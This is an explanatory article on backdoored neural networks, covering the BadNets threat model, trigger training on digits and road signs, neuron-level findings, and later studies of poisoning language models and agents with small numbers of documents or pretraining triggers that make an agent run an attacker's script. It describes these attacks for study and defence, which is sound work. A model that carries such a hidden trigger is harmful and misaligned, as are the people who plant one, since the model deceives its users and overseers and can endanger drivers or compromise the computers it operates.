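# BadNets: backdoored neural networks distributed as trusted models

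## What a backdoored model is and who has to trust it

A BadNet is a neural network that its maker has trained or edited to work properly except when an input carries a secret mark, and has then passed to somebody else as an ordinary model. The name comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a paper from New York University whose central example was a program that reads road signs from a car's camera. The program recognises stop signs about as well as an honestly built program does, but if a stop sign has a yellow Post-it note on it, the output changes to "speed limit". A car that relied on the program might drive straight through the junction.

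Security researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor or trojan, and the thing that switches it on, here the yellow note, a trigger. The company that puts the sign reader into a car received it from somebody else as a file of numbers. It has to decide whether to use that file, and it does not know about the backdoor or the note.

### Networks, weights and borrowed training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. A network that reads traffic signs takes an image as a list of numbers and outputs a probability for each kind of sign. Its answer is the kind with the highest probability. The network computes these probabilities in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sums.

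The number of layers, their sizes and the choice of fixed function make up the network's architecture, which a person designs and another person can inspect. The weights determine whether the network can tell a stop sign from a speed limit sign. There are millions of them, so engineers use an automated procedure called training to find them. A training program repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the answers are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. Nobody can tell what the network will do just by reading its weights, which is one reason Gu and colleagues called backdoors stealthy.

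A developer checks whether training has worked by testing the network on labelled examples set aside before training. These examples are called the validation set, and the network's accuracy is the share of them it gets right.

Training a large neural network from scratch is expensive. Gu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a large image network takes weeks of computation on many graphics processors. They also noted that the hourly price of one of Amazon's large rented machines hit its $144 maximum two days before that year's deadline for the field's biggest conference. Many people therefore pay an outside firm to do the training, or start from a model that somebody else has already trained, called a pre-trained model.

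A user who downloads a pre-trained model can run it as it is, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning), or keep part of the network and retrain the rest for a new task (transfer learning). The early layers of an image network tend to detect edges and shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. A user who wants to recognise Swedish road signs can therefore take a network trained on American ones, keep its early layers, and train new final layers in a few hours on a single processor. Hugging Face, a public site from which anyone can download models, listed 3,192,960 of them on its *Models* page in late October 2026.

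### The trainer, the user and the conditions of the attack

Security researchers start with a threat model, a description of who the attacker is, what they want and what they can do. The threat model in the 2017 BadNets paper has two parties, a trainer who supplies the model and a user who receives it. *Neural Trojans* (2017) has nearly the same pair, but calls them the vendor and the buyer. In its example, the vendor trains a face-recognition system to admit a spy as though the spy had legitimate access.

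In the first case, the user outsources all of the training to a firm. The user sends the firm a training set and a complete description of the architecture, and the firm sends back weights. Because the user does not fully trust the firm, the user tests the model on a validation set the firm has never seen and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches a target, a*. That target might come from the user's knowledge of the field, the score of a simpler model the user trained in-house, or a contract.

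Write B for the backdoored model that a dishonest firm returns, and H for the model that an honest firm would have returned. The attacker's first condition is:

accuracy of B on the user's validation set ≥ a*

In words, the backdoored model must get at least the required share of the user's test examples right, since otherwise the user will reject it on the spot. For the second condition, let P(x) equal 1 if the input x carries the trigger and 0 if it does not, and let l(x) be the answer that B gives to a triggered input. Then:

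for every x with P(x) = 1, B(x) = l(x) and l(x) ≠ H(x)

Whenever the trigger is present, the backdoored model must output a different label than the honest model would. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that label in advance, for instance so that a stop sign with a note on it is classified as a speed limit sign. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do.

These two conditions barely touch each other. One concerns the images in the validation set and the other concerns images with the trigger, and unless somebody happened to photograph a stop sign with a yellow note on it, no image falls under both. Nor is the user in a position to check the second. That would take knowledge of P, which is the attacker's secret, and a copy of H, which in this situation nobody has ever made. (If the user had an honest model of the same quality, there would be no reason to buy another.)

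P can stand for almost any property of an input. The trigger may be a sticker or a few pixels in a corner, but it may also be something that nobody has added. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows that speech-recognition models can be altered so that one particular person's ordinary voice sets off the backdoor. In a test with recordings of the actor Judi Dench, Whisper-medium output a phrase the researchers had chosen in place of her words for about 90% of new clips. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. That is true when somebody has to add a sticker, but not when the victim supplies the trigger by talking.

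Most real backdoors cannot meet the second condition's requirement of "every", as the 90% figure suggests. Experimenters therefore report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which it does what the attacker wants. The exact counting varies. *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) leaves out images that already produced the attacker's answer without the trigger, which is sensible because the trigger didn't change those answers.

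They also require more on ordinary inputs than the 2017 paper did. Their ideal backdoored model gives roughly the same answers as the original on these inputs, whereas the condition with a* only sets a minimum score. Two sign readers can both score 90% but make their mistakes on different signs. A BadNet can therefore meet the 2017 condition and still answer differently from a model without a backdoor on some ordinary images, which somebody with a trusted original could in principle detect.

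### When the user downloads a model and adapts it

In the other situation the user downloads B from a public site, tests it, and adapts it to a new task with private data. Call the adapted model B′, and call H′ the model that the same adaptation would have produced from an honest download. The 2017 paper gave the attacker two goals here, both about the adapted model. The longer journal version of 2019, by Gu, Liu and colleagues, also titled *BadNets*, has three:

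- B is accurate on the user's validation set for the original task.
- B′ is accurate on the user's validation set for the new task.
- For every x in the new task with P(x) = 1, B′(x) ≠ H′(x).

The first condition is a sensible addition because a careful user will test a downloaded model before putting work into it. The second is needed because the user will test again after adapting the model, and will discard it if it does badly on Swedish signs, even if nobody suspects an attack. The third no longer includes l(x), so the attacker doesn't need to obtain a chosen answer, only one that differs from the honest model's. This weaker requirement makes sense because an attacker who plants a backdoor in the original model can't know what classes a later user will want. In the paper, the American sign classifier had three classes and the Swedish one had five.

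Gu and colleagues consider the transfer learning attack harder than the attack on outsourced training, because the attacker controls only part of the training. The user then retrains the model on clean data, and the backdoor must still work afterward. They also point out that outsourced training is a special case of transfer learning in which the new task is the same as the old one and the user does no retraining.

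### What the attacker may and may not do

The threat model lets the attacker control training completely. They may add examples with chosen labels to the training data (training-set poisoning) and change settings such as the size of each weight update. They may even skip training and write the weights directly.

The 2017 BadNets threat model let the attacker edit a model's weights directly, although the experiments relied on poisoning the training data. Dabholkar and colleagues have since had AI agents edit the weights of published models that answer questions about images, without any training. The agents installed working backdoors by changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and the models' scores on ordinary inputs stayed close to the originals. In this threat model, the attacker downloads an honest model, alters it and uploads the result to a public site, so the person a user takes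 to be the trainer may never have trained a model.

The attacker is under two restrictions, the first of which is that they may not change the architecture. The user specified it and would see any added parts. This rules out the easiest backdoor to picture, in which a second small network runs in parallel to detect the trigger and an extra final layer overrides the normal output when the trigger is present. The attacker instead has to fit the trigger detector into the network the user asked for by setting only its weights, so a BadNet has the same layers, of the same sizes, as an honestly trained model.

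That restriction holds firmly when the user specified the architecture. It is weaker for a downloaded model, because the architecture comes from the same stranger as the weights. In that case it protects only users who compare the layers with a published design. Vassilev and colleagues list later attacks, called architectural backdoors, that do change the structure. They say these attacks apply when the user hands training to a more powerful party, such as a cloud service.

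The attacker also may not see the user's validation set, but this is probably not a serious handicap. An outside firm already holds the user's training examples, which are normally of the same kind as the validation examples, so a network that has properly learned to read road signs from the first set will also read those in the second.

### What a backdoor is not

People often confuse backdoors with adversarial examples, and road signs have added to the confusion because both attacks can involve stickers on a stop sign. An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool an honestly trained model. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built sign classifiers in the normal way. They then used a computer to search for patterns that would mislead the classifiers at varied distances, angles and lighting, using only colours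 that a printer could reproduce. The resulting black and white stickers, which looked like graffiti, made the classifier misread a real stop sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial traffic sign recognition systems, found that overall success rates were much lower than expected, although some published attacks succeeded every time against particular functions of particular systems.

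In the sticker attack, nobody has tampered with the model, and the attacker has to find a pattern that exploits its existing weaknesses. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first picks a pattern, such as a plain yellow square, and then makes the model respond to it. Recipients need different defences against the two. Switching to a trustworthy supplier addresses the risk of a backdoor but not adversarial examples, which threaten a network that the user trained at home just as much. A cure for adversarial examples probably wouldn't remove backdoors either. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to survive one because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat such inputs specially. That argument seems right, since a network that outputs "speed limit" for a yellow square is doing mechanically the same thing as one that outputs "stop" for a red octagon.

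Poisoning training data merely to lower a model's accuracy is a different kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters that added spam stuffed with words from legitimate email to the training data, causing the filter to block real messages. Such damage usually shows up in the standard performance figures. Gu and colleagues discuss a narrower attack, in which poisoning a tenth of a jointly trained model's data made it misclassify one target class 99% of the time. A validation set would have exposed this attack too, because the model misclassified ordinary members of the class even without a trigger.

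Data poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but an attacker can also poison data without creating one, or create one by editing the model's weights instead. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for research on backdoors, general data poisoning makes a model ineffective, while a trojan, or backdoor, is more specific and should leave the model's behaviour normal until the trigger appears.

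A model file can also carry malicious code, because some file formats allow program instructions that run as soon as somebody loads the file. These instructions can steal passwords or damage the computer even if the model never processes an image. A backdoor of the kind that Gu and colleagues built consists only of weights, in the same number and places as a clean model's weights, so a scanner that looks for hostile code has nothing to find. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers who had backdoored AI agents by editing a handful of neurons argued, in the words of TechRadar's headline, that *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. The official terminology doesn't separate the two threats, since Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for both malicious code from a model's supplier and tampering with the weights.

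One early attack is a borderline case. Geigel (2013), whom Krčo and colleagues credit with the first hidden trojan in a neural network, trained a network on a compromised dataset to encode a malicious program in its weights, which one specific input would trigger. But a network only multiplies and adds, so it cannot run a program stored in its weights. The attack therefore also needed modified code around the network, which treated the stored numbers as a payload when the right input arrived. Without that code, the payload would presumably have stayed inert. A BadNet needs no modified code, because standard software produces the attacker's answer just by running the weights correctly.

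## How the original backdoored networks were made and what they did

Because the user specifies the architecture, an attacker cannot add a separate trigger detector to the network. Gu and colleagues therefore tested whether changing only the network's weights could make it detect the trigger and replace its answer.

In the BadNets experiments, adding a backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between zero and a few percentage points, even though the same weights had to handle both the original task and the backdoor.

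### Training the trigger into the weights

Gu and colleagues created the backdoor by changing the training data, and used an ordinary training program to find the weights. They copied a random selection of the training images, added the trigger to each copy, and labelled it with the answer they wanted the trigger to produce. They then added the copies to the training set alongside the originals and trained the network on the mixture.

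Training shrinks the total error over all the examples, and with a poisoned training set that total has two parts:

total error = Σ L(B(x), correct label of x) + Σ L(B(t), attacker's label for t)

Here x is an ordinary training image, t is a copy with the trigger on it, and L measures how far the network's output is from the label. The training program treats both sums alike because it doesn't distinguish between their labels.

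Suppose the training set contains a picture of a 7 with the label 7, and the same picture with one bright pixel in the corner and the label 8. A network that ignored the corner would give both pictures the same answer and get one of them wrong. To get both right, its answer has to depend on the pixel, so training pushes the weights toward that dependence. If no ordinary picture is bright in that corner, the dependence doesn't harm the network's other answers.

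In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the size of each weight update and the number of images per update before the training error came down. A user who receives only the finished weights does not see these changes.

### Handwritten digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues used it to see how the attack works. They acknowledge that it is a "toy" benchmark, and nobody would gain much by corrupting a digit reader.

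In BadNets, the network trained without a backdoor had two convolutional layers followed by two ordinary ones, and it classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. Each filter responds strongly wherever the image matches its pattern.

The researchers tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Before training, they checked that this corner was dark in every ordinary digit image, so that none could set off the backdoor by accident.

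In the single-target attack, the network was trained to read one chosen digit as another, such as a 1 as a 5, when the trigger was present. Gu and colleagues trained a network for each of the 90 possible pairs, using the single-pixel trigger. On digits without the trigger, these networks misclassified between 0.45% and 0.67% of images, compared with 0.5% for the network without a backdoor.

The BadNets paper measured error on triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error means the attack succeeded. The highest error in any of the 90 networks was 0.09%, for 1s that the attacker wanted the network to read as 5s. The standard MNIST test set contains 1,135 images of the digit 1, so 0.09% is probably a single image.

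The more demanding all-to-all attack required the network to label every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 became a 4. The ordinary digit classifier learned to do this without any change to its architecture. An attacker free to change the architecture could instead have used two copies of the classifier, one with its outputs shifted by one, and a third network to choose between them. On ordinary images, the backdoored network had an error rate of 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor. That difference is about two digits in a test set of 10,000, which is too small to show that the backdoor improved the network. On triggered images, the backdoored network's error rate was 0.56%, measured against the shifted labels.

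The attack doesn't always work quite so well. For *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) built their own all-to-all digit network with a patterned trigger. It classified 97.8% of ordinary digits correctly, and the attack succeeded on 95.9% of triggered ones.

Gu and colleagues also varied the share of triggered images in the training data, using 10%, 33% and 50%. As the share rose, the network made fewer errors on triggered digits and more on ordinary ones. This follows from the formula above, because every added copy gives the attacker's labels more influence over the total. The effect was small, with all error rates between roughly 0.5% and 1.1%. The attack already worked at 10%, so an attacker whose network has to pass an accuracy test has good reason to poison only a small share of the data.

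### American road signs

The road-sign study used 8,612 images of American roads, in which people had marked the position of each sign and labelled it. The network had to sort the signs into stop signs, speed limit signs and warning signs.

This was harder than reading digits because a photograph taken from a car contains much besides the sign. The network used a standard design called Faster R-CNN, which has three parts. One extracts visual features from the whole photograph, another proposes rectangles where a sign might be, and the last classifies each rectangle as a particular kind of sign or as no sign. Gu and colleagues did not change this architecture.

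BadNets used three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note relative to the traffic sign. A program pasted the trigger onto the lower part of the signs in the training images and scaled it to fit. It didn't tilt the trigger to match the sign's angle, because the dataset didn't record angles.

In one version of the attack, the network was meant to read any stop sign with the trigger as a speed limit sign. The original results did not include, for comparison, how often a network without the backdoor makes the same mistake when the trigger is on a stop sign. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg give that rate in the notes to their published code, along with results from a rerun that split the images between training and testing slightly differently.

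| Network | Average clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | The same figure in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | not reported | under 1.5% |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% | 90.9% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% | 91.9% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% | 92.1% |

The clean network almost never misclassified a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, so the backdoor caused the high figures below it. The small differences between triggers probably mean little, because each experiment gives only one figure per network, and the most effective trigger was the bomb in the original experiment but the flower in the rerun.

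The network with the yellow-square backdoor lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on clean images, the one with the flower gained 0.2, and the one with the bomb lost 2.9. A strict user might notice a 2.9-point loss, but only if they knew that 90% accuracy was achievable.

Gu and colleagues also built networks with a random-target attack, in which each training image containing the trigger was given a randomly chosen wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network correctly classified only 1.3% of signs bearing it. A network trained without the backdoor correctly classified 82.0% of the same images, down from 90.0% without the square, presumably because the square covers part of the sign. On ordinary images, the backdoored network scored 86.4%. The paper calls this marginally lower than the other network's 90.0%, but a gap of 3.6 points seems more than marginal.

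An accuracy of 1.3% is far below chance for three classes, so the network must retain some information about the sign's true class and output a different one. If the yellow square only made the output random, the network would still be right fairly often.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repeated the random-target attack with 6,889 training images and 1,724 test images. They added one triggered copy of every training image, which means that half of the final training set was poisoned. Clean accuracy was 85%, and they report a success rate of 99.2%. They define success here as the proportion of the network's clean accuracy that the trigger destroys:

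attack success = 1 − (accuracy on triggered images ÷ accuracy on ordinary images)

By the same formula, the original network scores 1 − 1.3/86.4, or 98.5%, so the two experiments agree closely.

The road-sign result doesn't seem to depend on the American dataset either. Veldanda and Garg put a Post-it backdoor into a classifier of German road signs and measured 95.5% clean accuracy and 99.8% attack success. Nor does the sticker's appearance seem to matter much. *BadDet+* (2026), which uses a newer attack on two more recent detection networks, compares blue, green, red, yellow and multi-coloured squares on traffic signs and finds that colour made little difference to the attack, even though red and yellow squares blend in more easily with the signs.

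### One real sign with a real note

Up to this point every trigger was a digital addition to an existing photograph. To find out whether a physical object would work, Gu and colleagues stuck a standard yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, meaning that it gave that class a probability of 0.95. (They made sure that no cars were around, and took the note off again afterwards.)

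The network responded to a real note even though it had trained only with flat yellow squares that a program had pasted in. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need thousands of photographs of real signs with real notes, which would make the job much harder. But the test used one photograph of one sign. The 95% is the network's confidence in that single answer and does not measure how often the attack would work from a moving car, at dusk or in the rain. Unlike Eykholt and colleagues, Gu and colleagues did not film their sign from a passing car.

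Later work makes the result in the single photograph more credible. According to *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), a separate attack on lane-detection systems confirmed that real objects, in that case traffic cones, can activate a backdoor trained with digitally altered images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes a more systematic test on face recognition, using photographs of volunteers taken indoors and outdoors, with and without each of seven everyday objects. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) report successful physical attacks on recent sign detectors and on models that combine vision with language.

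*DETOUR* (2026) reports, however, that physical conditions strongly affect backdoors in object detectors, because the camera sees the trigger at different sizes, positions and angles. Faint triggers that blend into the image are affected most, since lighting changes, printing or a partly blocked view can erase them. A yellow note is probably easier to make work on a real road than a faint pattern. All of the triggers in the original study were plainly visible, so its results don't show how well the same method would work with a trigger that people can't see.

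### What the researchers found inside the networks

Unlike a recipient, Gu and colleagues had built the networks themselves, so they could show a network the same kind of image with and without the trigger and compare its internal activations.

The BadNets paper examined the digit networks' first convolutional layer, whose 16 filters are small enough to display as pictures. In both the single-pixel and pattern versions of the all-to-all attack, some filters appeared to be devoted to recognising the trigger. This judgement was made by eye, but it is plausible because a single filter can easily match a trigger that always has the same shape, size and position.

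Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the road-sign networks. Signs and the stickers on them appear in the photographs at many sizes and angles, so no single small pattern would match every sticker. They suggest that the network may build its trigger detector over several layers, the way image networks generally combine edges and patches of colour into larger shapes.

The evidence for such a detector came from the last convolutional layer of the network with the random-target backdoor. A neuron is a unit that outputs one number, and it fires when that number is clearly above zero. Gu and colleagues averaged each neuron's output over ordinary images and again over images with the yellow square. Three groups of neurons fired only when the square was present. The others gave about the same output in both cases.

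The same set of weights can produce two behaviours. On an ordinary sign, the backdoor neurons output almost nothing, so they barely affect later layers, and the network classifies the sign much as a clean network would. When the sticker is present, these neurons activate and shift the output away from the correct class.

The network can spare these neurons because it has more than its task requires. Liu and colleagues argue that the success of backdoor attacks implies this spare capacity. They found they could delete more than two thirds of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of their backdoored networks with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

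They also found backdoor neurons in two other kinds of network. One recognised faces and identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a chosen person. Its clean accuracy was 97.8% and its attack success rate was 100%. The other recognised spoken digits, and a certain background noise made it answer with the next digit up. Its clean accuracy was 99%, but the attack succeeded only 77% of the time.

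A recipient might therefore be able to find a backdoor by looking for neurons that never fire. In 2017, Gu and colleagues similarly suggested identifying and inspecting sections of the network that stay inactive during validation. But Liu and colleagues observed that some neurons stay inactive on both ordinary and triggered inputs, so inactivity alone doesn't identify a backdoor.

More seriously, the separation between ordinary neurons and backdoor neurons isn't a general rule. Veldanda and Garg retrained the sunglasses network after changing settings that every trainer has to choose, such as the size of the weight updates and the starting values of the weights. They obtained a version in which the backdoor neurons also fired on ordinary faces. Garg had helped establish the original finding as a co-author of the BadNets paper and *Fine-Pruning*.

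### Whether the findings carry over to larger models

The original networks were small. The digit reader had fewer than 300,000 weights, while the language models that many people now download have billions. The sign reader chose among only three classes. The basic method has still worked on newer and larger designs, sometimes with adjustments.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) applies the BadNets attack to three vision transformers, a newer type of image network, using ImageNet-1k, a large collection of everyday photographs. Poisoning 1% of the data failed on the two smaller models, so the researchers had to raise the share to 10%. They fine-tuned clean, already trained models on the poisoned data, which takes less computation than training from scratch. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) also installs BadNets backdoors by fine-tuning,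 with 10% poisoned data. In the vision transformers it examines, a backdoor's effect starts to appear around the fifth or sixth layer. That fits the idea that the network assembles a trigger detector step by step, though the type of network is different.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Gaperon's makers had deliberately trained a harmless backdoor into the models. A three-word Latin phrase makes them continue an English text in French, and another phrase makes them continue it in German.

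The researchers wanted to know whether the trigger used its own parts of the model. They looked at attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They ran the model on a text with a fake Latin phrase, replaced one head's output with its average output from texts with the real phrase, and measured how much more likely a French continuation became. They used the results to list the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger. They made a similar list for ordinary language choice by comparing texts that began in French with texts that began in English, and did the same for German.

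The lists overlapped heavily. They shared between three and six heads out of ten, while two random lists would usually share none. Lasnier and colleagues report this overlap as a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. They conclude that the backdoor largely takes over parts the model already uses to choose a language, so searching for abnormal internal activity could miss it.

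The difference between this and the 2017 finding may be smaller than it first appears. Gaperon could already write French, so the backdoor only had to activate that ability. The sign reader could already output "speed limit" too, and the neurons that stood out in it detected the sticker. A model might well need some new components to notice a trigger but very few to act on it. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors would also reuse existing parts.

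*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives evidence that both patterns can occur together. It compares a clean language model with a poisoned one, each on ordinary and triggered inputs, and examines their features, which are patterns of internal activity extracted by a separate program. Some features became strongly active only when the poisoned model received the trigger, much like the neurons reported in 2017. Others were already active on ordinary text and became more active with the trigger. Still others, which normally support the correct answer, became much less active when the trigger appeared.

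Even a feature that responds perfectly to the trigger may not cause the attacker's answer. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) extracted features from Gaperon. They deleted features while the trigger was present to see whether the model would go back to English, and strengthened features while it was absent to see whether the model would switch languages anyway.

In one set of experiments on the 8-billion-weight model, the best features for detecting the French and German triggers each scored 0.946 out of 1. Strengthening a feature made the model continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French, but no more than 7% in German. Antoun and colleagues think the likely reason is that the model was trained on far less German than French. Many other features also detected the trigger reliably, but deleting them rarely stopped the model from switching languages.

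The same caution applies to the 2017 maps of neuron activity, which show that certain neurons fire when the sticker is present but not that they cause the wrong answer. A later experiment by Liu and colleagues provides better evidence of causation. Deleting the neurons least active on ordinary inputs sharply reduced the success of the sign, face and speech backdoors.

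## Other ways a backdoor gets into a model, and who could put it there

In the attacks that Gu and colleagues built, a single dishonest trainer chose the poisoned images, ran the training and handed over the weights. More people usually contribute to a model on a public site. Strangers wrote the web pages it learned from, contractors may have written its fine-tuning examples, and somebody may have downloaded the finished model, changed it and uploaded it again. Researchers have planted backdoors from each of these positions, and the attacks differ in the access and effort they require and the evidence they leave.

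### People who supply some of the training data

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied a much weaker attacker than a dishonest trainer. This attacker can slip a few labelled images into a training set but knows nothing about the other images or the network. The researchers had in mind an insider who wants the face recognition system that controls their company's doors to mistake them for a colleague with wider access.

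Their training set held around 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, they added five slightly altered copies of one person's photograph, labeled with someone else's name. In all ten runs of the experiment, the trained system gave the false name to that photograph and to every new variation they tried. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a system trained without the added copies.

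Five poisoned images were enough when the trigger was one person's face. A trigger that anybody could wear, such as purple sunglasses, took 57 to reach a success rate of about 90%. When the researchers made the glasses faint in the training images, so that a person checking the data would overlook them, 57 images were still enough for purple sunglasses but gave only 7.25% success for large black-framed glasses. The researchers suspect the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face. When five friends tried on real sunglasses, two fooled the system in every photograph after 40 poisoned images, while the other three still failed in some photographs after 200.

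Such an attack leaves evidence in the training set, but it can be hard to spot. Chen and colleagues considered counting the images for each person, but this didn't help because the counts varied widely even without poisoning. They also tried discarding the 5% of images furthest from the average image, which removed none of the poisoned ones. Someone who receives a finished model has even less chance of finding the evidence, because they seldom get the training set.

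### Poisoned text in language models

Language models are much more exposed to this kind of attacker, because developers first train them on enormous collections of public text, a stage called pretraining, and anybody can publish a web page. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Larger models received more clean text, in the standard proportion of about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight.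 For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount.

The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared. Anthropic explains that researchers can measure this behaviour directly in a newly pretrained model, but can reliably measure a backdoor that writes insecure code only after training the model further for programming. The team gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (how unpredictable each token is) of its continuations. A rise of 50 already means the text is noticeably damaged.

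With 250 or more poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack never worked. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-weight model and 0.0035% for the smallest model, about twenty times as large a share, but the effect was similar. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered far more than their share of the training text.

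The smallest number of documents that worked in testing was 250, but the true minimum may be lower. In Anthropic's charts, the backdoor usually emerges after a model has trained on between 100 and 250 of them.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sells to the public.

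But 250 isn't a threshold for backdoors in general, because the number needed varies a great deal with the behaviour and the set-up. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of 4,500 examples of refusals (2%) was enough for a success rate above 90%. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make an agent (a model that acts by calling other programs) issue a hidden call. No agent learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples were 49% of the fine-tuning data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

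### What the 250-document result leaves open

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They also tested no model larger than 13 billion weights. Anthropic adds that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for more harmful behaviour, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into the training set. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

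Access to training data may be fairly cheap, at least for public collections. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia as it enters training sets. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), it would cost about $60 to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its some 400 million web images. Neither estimate accounts for developers filtering the data before they use it.

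Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. One of the triggers was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which might well occur on a computer at that company without any action by the attacker.

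When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the largest agent issued the harmful command on 92.7% of the test prompts with this trigger, and the smallest did so on 13.1%. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because an agent in use will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The figures therefore overstate the risk in any single encounter. A second trigger, a string of rare characters, worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest agent. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well on ordinary tasks as agents without the backdoor.

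These models trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much poison as the 250 documents contained. Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, which is close to the amount in those documents, and the trigger still worked on the largest agent, but only rarely. The two studies together therefore don't show that 250 web pages can make an agent dangerous. They do show that later training on clean data can fail to remove something planted in pretraining.

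Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others described the rule in ordinary prose, like technical documentation. The prose documents usually worked better, and they are also harder to filter out because they have no special format.

### Insiders and compromised providers

A company's staff, or anyone who breaks into its systems, may be able to control fine-tuning even if they had no influence on the original training. Krčo and colleagues assume this kind of access in their attack on speech recognition. They needed only two minutes of real recordings of the target, supplemented with imitations from a voice-cloning program.

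The attack made Whisper-medium less accurate at transcribing ordinary speech. On FLEURS, a set of recordings the researchers had not used in training, the share of words it got wrong rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. On LibriSpeech, which they had used, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.2%. A user who tested the model only on LibriSpeech, a standard choice, would probably not have noticed the change.

An insider who controls training can also poison far more of the data than an outsider. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider has to keep to a small share, typically 5% or less in earlier research, to avoid alerting the people building the model. A malicious builder has nobody to hide the data from and could poison all of it. Evidence that a defence works against 5% poisoning is therefore of limited use to someone who doesn't trust the builder.

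### Somebody who has the finished model but not its data

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but its publisher often keeps the training data private. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) showed in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that an attacker can retrain a model without that data. (This is a different Liu from the one who co-wrote *Fine-Pruning*.) They generated substitute training data by searching for inputs that the model confidently assigned to each of its classes. The resulting pictures mostly looked nothing like the people they represented, but they let the researchers retrain part of the network without ruining its ordinary performance.

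The attacker could choose the trigger's shape, such as a small logo, and its position, but a program then computed colours that strongly activated neurons already in the network. A logo with arbitrary colours worked poorly. This attacker therefore has less freedom than a dishonest trainer, who could pick a yellow square as the trigger.

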